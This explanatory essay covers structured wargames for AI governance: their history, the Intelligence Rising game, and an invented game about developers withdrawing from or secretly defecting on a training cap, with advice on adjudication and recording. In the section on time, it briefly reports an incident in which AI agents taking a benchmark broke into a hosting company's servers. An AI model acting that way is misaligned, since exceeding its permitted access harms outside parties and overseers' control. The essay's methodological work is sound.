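# Structured wargames for AI governance and the stability of coalitions

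## What is a structured wargame, and why is it used for AI governance?

A structured wargame is an exercise in which people play roles, make decisions under fixed rules and face the consequences. Armies invented the method to rehearse battles. Planners later applied it to diplomacy, disaster relief and business, and since 2017 researchers have used it to think about artificial intelligence. In a game about AI, one player might act as president of the United States and another as the head of a company that trains AI models. The organisers describe a situation, the players decide how to respond, and the organisers work out the results. The players then make their next decisions in the situation that they have created.

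A run is one complete play of a wargame by one group of players. The control team, also called the white cell, runs the game and handles adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' actions. An inject is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. In the debrief after play, the players explain their decisions.

There is no single agreed definition of a wargame. NATO describes it as a simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules, data and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) did not adopt that definition because it doesn't mention the players' decisions, and chose one in which decisions and events shape each other. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) also includes players' decisions but defines a wargame more broadly, as a reality-based decision-making game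 for one or more human players that needs neither an enemy nor a war.

### Scenarios, simulations, models and forecasts

A scenario document describes how events could unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Herman Kahn pioneered the technique at RAND, an American research institute, in the 1960s, and that Royal Dutch Shell made it famous by using it to steer through the 1973 oil crisis. Readers cannot change the events in a scenario document, but most wargames start from a scenario and then let the players change what happens. Discussing a scenario does not make it a wargame either. The UK Ministry of Defence, following the political scientist Rex Brynen, does not count discussions as wargames if they have no opposing sides, no chain of cause and effect between actions, and no passage of time.

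Wargames and computer simulations differ mainly in where the decisions come from. A wargame relies on human players, while a simulation runs a model forward in time and can do so without them. Hogan and Brennen keep to this distinction even though they build software that plays games by itself: strictly, they write, a game without human players is a "simulated wargame". A simulation can also run inside a wargame, calculating losses or budgets. A model takes a lot of work to build but is then easy to rerun with many variations, whereas a game is easy to set up but takes up busy people's time and never repeats exactly. Simulations can be used to explore as well as to predict. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) takes up Bankes's older distinction between models that gather established knowledge into a stand-in for the real system and models that people use to explore. On that account, exploration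 is the more valuable use in policy, where the parties often disagree about what the problem is.

Game theory leaves out more detail. In its simplest models, each player has a short list of actions, and a payoff matrix gives every player's reward for each combination of actions. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that such games have no state, meaning no situation that one move changes and the next move starts from. The analyst also has to know the payoffs in advance. In a wargame about AI, nobody knows the payoffs, and a player may propose an action that the designer never thought of.

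A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome. RAND, in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), states that wargames do not predict the future, and the UK Ministry of Defence says a game can show that an event is plausible but not that it is probable. However, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, credit role-play with forecasting conflicts better than unaided judgement.

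### From free play to fixed rules

Wargames differ most in how much the rules settle beforehand. In free play, at one extreme, players describe any action that would be possible in real life, and an experienced umpire judges the result. At the other extreme, players choose actions from a menu, and tables or dice determine the result. Many games fall in between, with rules that give a result the umpire may overrule. Another method is consensual, with players and umpires agreeing on what happened.

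Free-form and rigid games both have drawbacks. Shubik and Brewer (1971), writing at RAND, reported in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* the complaint that free-form games cannot be replicated and yield no tangible research results, while rigid games prevent players from exploring interesting branches that the designer left out. Avin and colleagues ran into the same trade-off with AI. Their early games had almost no rules and covered a very wide range of futures, from secret research programmes to AI and religion, but the variety made patterns hard to find. Patterns began to appear once they fixed the roles and laid out a tree of technologies for players to develop, but some of these patterns came from the rules. Faced with a long menu of research options, players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. The designers conceded that this was partly an artefact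 of their system, though they also suspected that it captures something real about fast technical progress.

Practitioners distinguish several formats, mostly by the time each one takes:

- A decision game lasts an hour or two. The organisers give players a prompt, ask what they would do and ask why. Often there is no adjudication, because the answers feed a discussion and change nothing in the scenario. By the stricter definitions above, that makes it a borderline case.
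- A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based game, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to a scenario. One facilitator can often run it alone. In HAIWIRE, an open-source example that Hogan and Brennen describe, a small group draws a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and has to respond to each.
- In a matrix game a player proposes an action and gives specific arguments for why it would succeed. Others argue against it, and an umpire rules after a short, timed debate. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the payoff matrices of game theory.
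- A multi-day game can run for more than a week and take a year to plan, with a sizeable control team and people to take notes. It models complicated interactions best.

Longer formats yield more detailed information, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise weighing that against the cost. A cheap decision game can help identify which scenarios justify a larger one.

### What a game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, a researcher at RAND, sorted policy games by purpose in a scheme that is now a common reference point. She classified them by whether they serve to understand a problem or to address it, and by whether research on that problem is at an early or mature stage.

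| | Early research | Mature research |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a problem | System exploration | Alternative conditions |
| Addressing a problem | Innovation | Evaluation |

Researchers could use four types of game to study an imaginary agreement among AI companies to train no model above a certain size. A system exploration game would draw out experts' mental models of how such an agreement might develop, including who would check compliance or what would happen to idle computing power. The result would describe what those experts believe, including any mistakes. An alternative conditions game would put comparable groups through the same situation with one thing changed, such as whether there are inspections, and the finding would be the difference between the groups. An innovation game looks for options that break with the status quo. A single good idea from one run can justify it,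 although the game doesn't show that the idea works. An evaluation game judges what players did against a standard, such as a procedure for reporting accidents, so its conclusions depend on the quality of that standard.

A fifth purpose is teaching, which aims to change the players themselves. Bartels, writing about games in military education, warns that players in open role-playing games may learn false lessons that the experience deeply reinforces. She recommends activities after the game to correct these lessons.

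A game's purpose therefore limits what its results can show. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that analysts routinely treat exploratory games as if they had tested a hypothesis. Most traditional games are run once, with no control case, so an observer cannot tell whether the factor being studied caused the outcome or whether that group of players would have reached it anyway. Such a game shows only one potential future, and they argue that researchers need repeated runs, random assignment of players and a comparison group to conclude more. They used this approach in a nuclear crisis game called SIGNAL, in which they varied the weapons available to the players and found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

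Much of the evidence from AI wargames comes from Intelligence Rising, in which players run states and companies racing towards advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as designed primarily for teaching, but they also draw strategic lessons from 43 runs of it. I'd be reluctant to discard those lessons, but they are hypotheses from experienced observers, and nobody set up the runs to test them.

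### From Prussian staff officers to AI role-play

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s with *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"), a set of rules for representing battlefield manoeuvres devised by two officers, von Reiswitz and his son. The chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced it to the army in 1824, and other armies copied it. In 1905 the British Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34 days, by which time the Germans had won, and the planners reworked their mobilisation. The UK Ministry of Defence tells this story in a handbook it wrote to revive wargaming, so we should expect the handbook to favour successes. Still, the game was useful because it exposed a flaw in the plan, whether or not a war followed.

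In the 1950s RAND applied the method to politics. Its mathematics division built a quantitative "Cold War Game", and its social science division built a rival, open-ended version. Goldhamer and Speier, who worked on the open-ended version, claimed three benefits for it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959): it educated people, it tested strategies before they were tried in the real world, and it pointed to problems that needed more research. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher kept revising it, and at a 2019 design workshop in Oxford it became the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising.

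### Why AI governance attracts the method

Avin and colleagues justified using role-play with a checklist from earlier writers on the method. According to the checklist, role-play suits problems in which outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, large organisations may have to work together, big changes lie ahead and the decision-makers are in conflict. AI governance meets all of these conditions rather well.

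AI governance also has few decisive actors, because the newest models need enormous computing power, which concentrates control over AI in a small number of companies and states. One game can include most of them, but leaving everyone else out can mislead. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their games take the viewpoint of the powerful and neglect people at the margins, and they note that AI has a growing number of stakeholders.

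No government has yet had to manage the arrival of an AI system that transforms its economy and its armed forces at once, so there is little precedent to study. Goldblum and Reddie recommend games for situations like this, where observational data hardly exist. Data are even scarcer because companies and governments keep much of their work secret from outsiders and from each other. In a game, the designer can decide who knows what and watch how people act on partial information. But the designer is usually an outsider too, so the hidden facts in the game are guesses about the real ones.

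Wargames suit AI governance mainly because what one government or company will do about AI depends on what it expects the others to do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the resulting impasse, in which every major player professes support for responsible AI but defers concrete limits because it wants to stay ahead. Over a few turns of a game, officials can say whether they would accept a limit, see a rival's answer, doubt it and then answer again, which they could not do in a survey.

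### Coalitions, withdrawal and defection

A coalition here is a group of developers or states that have accepted a common restraint or programme, whether by treaty, contract or pledge. Players also form looser alliances, which Avin and colleagues saw between governments, between a government and its companies, and even between the heads of rival AI laboratories. These alliances may require only goodwill, whereas a coalition has terms that a member can stop keeping.

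A coalition member can stop honoring the terms by withdrawing or by defecting. It withdraws when it openly announces that the terms no longer bind it, and defects when it breaks them while still claiming to be a member, often in secret. Game theorists use "defect" for any failure to cooperate, and the players in a prisoner's dilemma have no membership to resign, so the standard model does not distinguish defection from withdrawal, although the difference matters a great deal in practice.

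Suppose five companies agree not to train models above a certain size. If one gives ninety days' notice that it will leave, the other four can bargain with it, punish it or leave too. If it instead stays and secretly trains a larger model, the others keep restraining themselves because they wrongly believe it is complying, and they will find out only through an inspection, a leak or the finished product. Suspicion can do similar damage even when nobody has cheated, since a member that wrongly believes it is being deceived may stop complying too. Avin and colleagues built their more structured game partly to see how players respond when they suspect others of secret research. A game can be used to study this only if its rules permit hidden actions and give the other players some chance of discovering them.

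Defection and withdrawal both assume an agreement with terms definite enough to break. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that the risk reports companies file under the G7's Hiroshima Process are voluntary. A company that files none has therefore not defected, and it has little reason to bother withdrawing.

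## How is a game about an AI coalition designed?

The designer of a game about a coalition has to choose the research question, the teams, each team's goals and information, the actions it may take, the resources the rules track, the pace of time and how the game ends. Perla, Weuve and colleagues, in their work on how professional military wargames go wrong, divide a game into similar elements, including objectives, scenario, rules and participants. Any of these design choices can push players towards keeping an agreement or breaking it.

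Intelligence Rising is a useful case because its designers have published many of their choices and the reasons for them. The game had a tabletop version in 2019 and an online version in 2020. Players used the online version in the runs that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, whether they met in person or by video.

### The research question

According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones produce specific hypotheses. A broad question might be "How might competition over AI unfold?" A more focused one, such as "Does a developer stay in a slowdown after another developer has left?", needs a game that starts with the slowdown already in force, because players in a game built for the broad question may never reach an agreement, or may reach one in the last half hour.

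Avin and colleagues wrote seven questions for their structured game, including how far states will pay for the harm that their own companies cause and what leads a developer to keep a project secret. None is about what happens to an agreement after one party leaves. Players in Intelligence Rising therefore make their own agreements, on different terms and at different times, which makes the collapses of these agreements hard to compare.

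Teaching aims also shape what can happen in a game. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists three functions for the exercise: making radically transformative AI feel more plausible, teaching lessons from AI governance research, and helping researchers study how the players think. "Radically transformative" means bringing practically irreversible change to most important parts of life. A game meant to make such AI feel plausible has to let it arrive, so its arrival in repeated runs is not evidence about the real world.

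### Which actors get a team

The 2019 version had eight characters in four organisations: China's president and defence minister, the US president and secretary of defense, and the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Tencent and Alphabet. In later runs, a team usually had two or three players, and some runs included Microsoft or Baidu.

The designers had tried a much wider range of roles in their free-form games, where people played health departments, weapons makers, advocacy groups, think tanks, the European Union and the United Nations. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these roles were dropped because teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had very few actions open to them and tended not to affect the outcome much. The designers still think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be worth running.

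Their reasoning is partly circular. In a free-form game the facilitator decides what a protest or a UN resolution achieves, so an advocacy group has little influence if the facilitator believes such groups have little. The test also measured influence on AI development, but a small member can matter to a coalition simply by staying in it. If the others will stay only while enough members remain, as threshold models assume, a small member's departure may leave too few.

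Developers who never signed the agreement also affect whether a coalition holds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small startups have led much of the most innovative work, yet in their game startups appear only as sudden shocks that the facilitator introduces. In a game about a slowdown, progress by outsiders gives members a strong reason to leave, so a facilitator who decides how fast outsiders move also decides how hard it is for members to stay.

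Adding a team can bias a game in the other direction. *AGI development role-playing game*, a variant that one player of Intelligence Rising wrote up, includes a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Every negotiation therefore has an advocate for caution, whether or not one would take part in real negotiations.

### Goals and private information

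The online version introduced formal victory conditions, which are described in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players. A team wins if its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, which in this game means a system that pursues goals as an agent) or CAIS (comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems with similarly broad abilities). Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety measures.

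A coalition that keeps every member until the last turn avoids the collective loss, but this doesn't count as a win for any team. A victory by power requires a lead over the other teams, so one team's gain is a setback for its rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. Players who break a treaty may be acting as they think a government would, or they may be trying to win. The organisers have to ask them in the debrief, because the moves look identical. *AGI development role-playing game* gives each team its own goals, resources and weaknesses, and makes declaring a winner optional. That design seems the better starting point for a coalition game.

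Players learn their roles from one sheet about their organisation and another about their character. Designers need to word these sheets carefully. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same briefing material differently depending on their assigned role. Describing a rival as "secretive" in a sheet may do as much to end an agreement as anything the rival does later.

Avin and colleagues also advised that, in their free-form games, about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. If players judge the odds well, surprises will be about as common in the game as in life. But a game with forty actions would then contain about four unlikely ones, and if one of them is a treaty breach, the rest of the game depends on it.

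### What players may do

Each turn, a team in Intelligence Rising chooses two open-ended policy actions, which can be anything from lobbying to a naval blockade, and separately allocates its research effort. The two-action limit means that players have to prioritize and that diplomacy competes with their other policies. A state that uses one action on inspections has only one left for everything else it wants to do that turn.

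Under the rules in the slides, a team must assign all of its AI talent every turn, either to basic technologies or to products and capabilities, so a company can slow down by moving researchers to safety but not by leaving them idle. This makes a pause harder to carry out than it might be in reality, so we should be careful about treating the constant pursuit of new technology in the game as evidence of how real companies behave.

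Teams may keep actions and research secret, and the facilitator then works out the results in private. The slides require at least one of the two policy actions to be public. In an optional defection check, after players sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification. Linking cheating to verification in this way is sensible, but the facilitator's question suggests cheating to players who might not have thought of it, just after they have promised not to.

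All teams commit to their actions before they learn what the others have chosen. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the same rule in a simulation in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne argues that leaders in a crisis have to predict what an opponent will do, whereas players who move one after another can work out the best move by reasoning backwards from the end. In a coalition game, simultaneous moves also help show whether one member followed another. If two members give notice in the same turn, neither was reacting to the other's announcement, although one may have expected it. If the second gives notice a turn later, it may have been following the first.

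Payne also had each player choose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. A coalition game can do the same. Each turn, a member announces that it is keeping to the terms, and the control team records whether it is.

### The resources and technologies that the rules track

Players use the four power scores to carry out policy actions and, in the online version, to win. AI talent originally stood for researchers, data and computing power together, but the designers later gave computing power its own mechanism at a participant's request. That separation is essential in a game about a cap on the size of training runs, because computing power is what an inspector would try to measure.

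The technology tree determines the order in which research becomes possible. In the slides, a technology called General Language Model adds one point of talent, a product based on language technology adds one point of budget, and a capability called Automated Propaganda adds one point of soft power. Teams that advance therefore gain resources that let them advance faster. Restraint helps protect global stability, but every team shares that benefit, including those that showed no restraint.

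In the online version, the designers simplified the tree into two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Each lane has numbered levels, and radically transformative AI arrives at the fourth. This makes the game easier to play, but it also lets everyone see where research is heading. Players could write a treaty that bans level four. Real negotiators have no numbered levels and would have to argue about what to ban, so the game probably makes drafting a treaty look easier than it is.

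The dice rules can also let a player cheat with little effect on their permitted work. In the 2019 version the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and in the slides a five or a six is a success. Suppose that one success completes a project. A company with six units of talent on a permitted project then has a 91% chance of completing it. If the company secretly moves two of them to a forbidden project, the chance for the permitted project falls by 11 percentage points, to 80%, and the forbidden one has a 56% chance. If a project needed three successes, two units of talent could not complete it in one turn.

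The online version also added "concerns", harmful consequences of AI that players can try to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for states to deal with, unless governments act early. So when governments fall behind in play, the design is partly the reason. Governments were also at a disadvantage because they had to invent their policies, while companies chose their research from a prepared menu. In 2023 the designers gave governments a menu too, a policy tree based on recent research into governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their analysis. Comparing games with and without the tree would help to show how much of the governments' slowness came from not having a menu.

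### How time passes

A turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years. CSER describes sessions of about four hours that often cover ten to fourteen years, and the slides plan for four to six rounds, each giving negotiators about thirty minutes for two years of diplomacy. If a company leaves an agreement, the other teams cannot take a formal action in reply until the next turn, when the company may have done two years of extra research. Two-year turns are also too long for the rules to represent a notice period of ninety days.

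The designers also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to consider that progress might be quicker than expected, and to keep the politics recognisable, since few people can role-play the world of 2100. Avin and colleagues pointed out this bias towards fast progress in every debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later judged that the accelerated pace had turned out more accurate than they expected. The pace also affects how players treat an agreement, because when one turn can bring a new generation of AI, a member that waits a turn before responding to cheating takes a large risk.

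Shorter turns suit questions about trust and proof. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses six one-month turns. Its game is about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same game runs under three standards for proving what the agents intended. The actors may accept the agents' written reasoning, only their behaviour, or the reasoning if a second source supports it. The paper calls the exercise a test bed for adjudication rather than a wargame in the professional sense, because every role follows a script in the runs it reports. A coalition game could vary the standard of proof in the same way, but with players who are free to react.

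### How the game ends

A known last turn weakens any agreement whose members stay because they fear what others will do later. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a player who gains by cheating then has nothing to lose. If everyone expects cheating on the last turn, good behaviour on the turn before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. People rarely reason that far back, but they do notice when a session is nearly over. *AGI development role-playing game* ends after its fifth round. Intelligence Rising varies between four and six rounds, though players can guess when it will end from the time set aside for the session.

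Payne's results suggest that a deadline can change which model wins. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games against the other two models, but a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. There were only 21 games, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, and the players were not people. Still, a ranking based on just one kind of game would have been wrong for the other.

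The last event in Intelligence Rising is usually a dice roll to determine whether the new AI system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the roll is typically still needed even if an agreement has held and nobody has tried to violate it. The game can therefore end in disaster even when the coalition has worked well, or end safely after it has broken down. Researchers who want to study the agreement should record when members leave and when they cheat, and treat the final outcome separately.

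### An invented game about a joint slowdown

The following game is an invented example that nobody has run, and its numbers only show how the design choices fit together. Its research question is whether members of a slowdown are more likely to leave after one developer openly leaves.

In the game, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed with two states, Norland and Sudland, not to train AI models above a certain size. Alder and Birch are based in Norland, and Cedar in Sudland. Each turn lasts three months. Teams score points for achieving their own goals, and nobody wins by finishing ahead of the others.

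| Team | Points per turn inside the agreement | Points per turn outside | One-off cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4, minus 1 for each other developer outside | 6 | 4 |
| Birch | 4, minus 1 for each other developer outside | 5 | 4 |
| Cedar | 4, minus 1 for each other developer outside | 4 | 4 |
| Norland and Sudland (each) | 4, minus 1 for each developer outside | 3 | 3, and access to inspection results |

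Developers inside the agreement earn points that represent shared safety research and government contracts, and these points fall as customers move to developers with stronger models. Developers that leave lose those contracts and a deposit. The states gain from a lower risk of accidents and from knowing what the developers are doing. Each developer knows its own earnings outside the agreement, while the other teams know only that the figure lies between 4 and 6.

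Training above the cap puts every team at risk. After the last turn, the control team rolls a ten-sided die once for each turn that each developer spent above the cap, and for every 1 rolled, each of the five teams loses five points. Each turn a developer spends above the cap therefore lowers every team's score, including the developer's own, by an average of half a point. The rolls come at the end so that a chance accident partway through a run doesn't change what the players do next.

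Before anyone has left, Birch gets 4 points a turn by staying and an average of 4.5 by leaving, so it would need eight turns outside to recover the 4 points it loses when it leaves. Once Alder has left, Birch gets only 3 points a turn by staying, so leaving brings an extra 1.5 points a turn and recovers the loss within three turns. Cedar would still need eight turns, but only three if Birch also leaves. The states have no reason to leave until two developers are outside.

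Players who only did this arithmetic would follow Alder out one by one, and the result would only reflect the payoffs the designer chose. The rules therefore let teams give points to each other. If Birch follows Alder, it gains 1.5 points a turn, while Cedar and the two states each lose 1.5. If those three each gave Birch one point a turn to stay, all four would be better off than if Birch left. Players may not find such a deal in time or trust each other to keep it, especially as Birch can exaggerate what it would earn outside.

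The two states run a joint inspectorate, and developers can't inspect each other. Every turn, the inspectorate checks each developer still in the agreement and has a one-in-three chance of discovering secret training. The rules fix this chance for each developer rather than the total number of inspections, because otherwise Alder's departure would leave fewer sites to inspect and make cheating riskier for the others. The states see the results and decide whether to publish them. A developer earns two extra points a turn from secret training and loses four if discovered. After accounting for the risk of an accident, the average gain is about 0.17 points a turn, close enough to zero that players' judgement should matter more than the arithmetic.

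A team that wants to leave announces its decision publicly and remains bound for one more full turn. A developer that gives notice in turn three is still under the cap in turn four and free of it from turn five. The other teams can use that time to bargain, prepare or give notice themselves. A team that leaves cannot rejoin, which keeps the runs simple but makes leaving more serious than it would be under many real agreements.

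Alder's players receive sealed orders. In a withdrawal run, they give notice in turn three and read a prepared statement that cites a change in business plans and accuses nobody of cheating. In a control run, they read a statement of the same length in the same turn, confirming that Alder will stay, and they keep to the terms until the end. Both statements draw attention to Alder, so the difference between the runs is the withdrawal itself. The orders also require Alder to refuse every offer to change its mind, which is a weakness because other teams may conclude that bargaining is useless.

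Everything else stays the same in both versions: the role sheets, the points, the time for negotiation, the control team and a list of dice results drawn up in advance. The organisers randomly assign each group to a version. For each pair of runs, one of each version, they draw a length of between eight and twelve turns and tell players only the range. The versions are identical until Alder speaks, so any differences in play before then show how much groups vary regardless of version.

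Every run lasts at least eight turns, and the main measure is how many of the other four teams have given notice that they will leave by the end of turn eight. The control team also counts the turns of secret training, since the number of departures doesn't include them.

Teams in the control runs are free to leave, and some probably will. Suppose that Birch leaves in seven of ten withdrawal runs and in three of ten control runs. If Alder's departure made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With twice as many runs and the same proportions, that probability falls below 3%. However, the organisers would then need four hundred people, with two players on each team.

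## How is a game run, judged and recorded?

Much of the work of running a game comes before anyone plays it. Burns describes how the US Naval War College prepares its games in the college's *War Gamers' Handbook*. Its staff run about forty game projects a year and allow roughly nine months to prepare a major one. Each project has a designer, a lead adjudicator who manages the umpiring, and an analyst who plans which data to collect and how to store and analyse them. They work together from the start, because otherwise the players may make moves that nobody can judge or decisions that nobody has recorded. Intelligence Rising is a much smaller operation. Most of its games had a single facilitator, who ran the session and judged the actions. The team encouraged these facilitators to write up their games afterwards.

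### A session from briefing to debrief

In the invented slowdown game, the developers Alder, Birch and Cedar and the states Norland and Sudland have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. Before players learn their roles, they fill in a questionnaire about their own views. Each then gets a packet with the role sheets, the rules and any private information. Birch's packet contains its true earnings outside the agreement, and Alder's contains a sealed envelope that its players open in turn three. The control team explains the rules to everyone and plays a practice turn, so that confusion about the rules isn't mistaken for strategy later.

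A turn might take half an hour. For the first fifteen minutes the teams negotiate, all together or in private. Each team then writes its orders and reasons on a move sheet, and hands the sheet in before seeing anyone else's. The control team resolves all the orders together, announces the public results and gives each team its private ones. It needs a fixed sequence for resolving orders. For example, if Cedar gives Birch a point to stay and Birch gives notice in the same turn, the rules must determine whether Birch keeps the point.

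Players have nothing to do while the control team works, and Burns advises designers to plan for this gap. One alternative to separate turns is running time, in which the clock never stops and, for example, thirty minutes in the room represent a day in the game. This produces a steadier flow of decisions, but separate turns are still preferable for studying withdrawal because they show what each team knew when it decided.

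Injects can come from a script, or the control team can write them during play to force a particular decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Players then had to deal with signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Escalation like this tests how people cope with bad information. In an experiment that compares runs, the injects have to be scripted so that every run gets the same events at the same time. For example, if an outside startup releases a strong new model in turn six of one run, it must do so in turn six of the others.

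The debrief works best in two steps. Players first write down why they made their main decisions, before they learn who was cheating. The control team then reveals the secret actions, and the players discuss them. If the control team reveals the actions first, players tend to remember having suspected the cheating all along.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players of Intelligence Rising were more engaged and more inventive in person than online. Facilitators also lost track of online games more easily, with many video chats and private messages running at once. The researchers didn't think any of this directly changed the stories that emerged, and they pooled both kinds of game.

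### One turn, judged in four ways

Suppose that the organisers of the slowdown game let each team add one open-ended action to its orders. In turn three of a withdrawal run, the move sheets contain the following:

- Alder gives notice that it will leave.
- Birch secretly trains a model above the cap.
- Norland demands electricity records from every data centre on its territory, to look for hidden training.
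- Cedar and Sudland keep to the terms and do nothing else.

Alder's notice needs no judgement. The inspectorate has its usual one-in-three chance of catching Birch, but it misses, according to the list of dice results drawn up in advance. Norland's demand still has to be judged, and the next result on the list for a twenty-sided die is 11.

Under fixed rules, inspection is the only way to discover secret training, so the demand achieves nothing. The teams start turn four knowing only that Alder is leaving.

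With stated odds, Norland's players write on their sheet that the demand has a 55% chance of exposing any hidden training. A roll of 10 or more has that probability, so the 11 succeeds. Birch loses four points, and Norland has proof of cheating that it can publish or keep for bargaining. This method also upsets the game's balance. Under the original rules, a developer gained an average of about 0.17 points a turn from secret training. If Norland can repeat its demand every turn at 55%, Birch's total chance of being caught rises from 33% to 70%, and it loses an average of 1.3 points a turn by training secretly.

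A matrix game, such as the introductory *Kazhdyy Gorod*, would settle the matter by argument. Norland argues that large training runs use a lot of power. Birch replies that its ordinary services do too, and that the records won't distinguish between them. The facilitator finds this persuasive and cuts the demand's chance of success to 40%, which requires a roll of 13 or more, so the demand fails. But everyone has now heard Birch argue against it. Birch had to either draw attention to itself or let the demand go ahead at better odds, which is why matrix arguments suit open actions better than secret ones.

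A facilitator who rules by judgement alone already knows that Birch is cheating. She might decide that the records show an odd rise in power use at one Birch site but not its cause, and tell Norland so in private. Another facilitator might decide, just as reasonably, that Norland's officials would need six months to understand the records. A wish to keep the session interesting could also influence either ruling.

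Even when teams give identical orders, Birch's cheating may be unknown, proven to Norland, suspected by everyone or hinted at to one team. If Cedar gives notice of withdrawal in turn four, it may be reacting to Alder's departure or to Birch's cheating, so the organisers can't count it as a response to Alder. A study of withdrawal should use fixed rules for anything that affects whether teams stay. Open-ended actions are better suited to games that look for new ideas.

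### The influence of the umpire

CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* classifies adjudication methods partly by how far chance can affect the result. Dice can make an umpire look more neutral than he is, because someone still has to set the odds.

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common methods become unreliable when a game explores a new problem with little experience or data behind it. He thinks one cause is that organisers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are actually the dominant players. AI governance is such a problem. An umpire cannot look up how a government would respond to the first company to leave a treaty on AI training, and so has to rely on their own beliefs.

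Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators of their own game had to judge free-form actions on the spot, and that they differed in how they handled, for example, the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system. Rulings on either can decide how a game ends. A facilitator who thinks nationalisation is easy gives governments a way to hold a company to an agreement, which a stricter facilitator would not.

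*Thumb on the scale* is a rare measurement of how much the judging method matters. Its author, Daniel Epstein, took 378 actions from nine scripted games about the Hugging Face break-in and had them judged again by different methods, using the same dice rolls. In the original rulebook, the player's stated odds set the target number, with a bonus or penalty for the balance of arguments and for resources. These adjustments raised the average chance of success from the 59% that players claimed to 74%.

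Epstein used AI models as judges and had some of them judge the same actions twice. When they set the target themselves, 14 to 16% of the results changed the second time. When they started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, only 3 to 6% did. Checking the success rate for signs of a biased umpire would have missed most of the judges' disagreement with the rulebook. In one case, letting the judge set the target reversed 47 of the rulebook's results but raised the number of successes only from 271 to 280. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI judges changed how often that finding appeared.

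The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and human umpires may be more or less consistent than these models. It measures whether rulings are stable, and a stable ruling can still be wrong. Its most useful lesson for a coalition game is to report how many rulings each conclusion depends on. For example, a report that claims cheating destroys agreements should tell readers if the claim rests on four discoveries of cheating, all decided by a facilitator.

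Organisers can limit an umpire's influence in several ways, most of which take little effort. They can rotate adjudicators between runs and have them write down the reason for each ruling. In a method devised by the wargame designer Tom Mouat, everyone present estimates the odds independently, they all reveal their numbers at once, and the group uses the median. Mouat also records the spread of the estimates, since wide disagreement is informative. When Epstein tried a version with four AI judges, though, the spread did not show which rulings were fragile.

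### How play becomes data

Burns lists the main records for each team as its move sheets, its survey answers and the notes of an observer who sits with it. The move sheet gives the team's decision and reasons, and the observer's notes show how the team reached that decision. If in turn four Cedar's players consider leaving but decide against it, and then they leave in turn six, the move sheets alone would make the departure look sudden.

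Players' reasons matter as much as their moves. Downes-Martin also attributes unreliable games to designers who make the players' decisions the main output. Two teams may leave a coalition in the same turn, one because it fears falling behind and the other because it no longer trusts the inspectors. A better inspection system might have persuaded only the second team to stay.

Questionnaires can measure what players expect. In the slowdown game, the organisers could privately ask every player at the end of each turn how many members they expect to remain a turn later. If the answers fall after Alder's notice and teams then leave, that supports the idea that departures spread through expectations. The question may itself prompt players to consider leaving, so the organisers have to ask it in the control runs as well. Questionnaires before and after the game also have to be given in the control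 runs, because a day of playing may itself make players more pessimistic about agreements. The effect of Alder's withdrawal is the change in answers in the withdrawal runs minus the change in the control runs.

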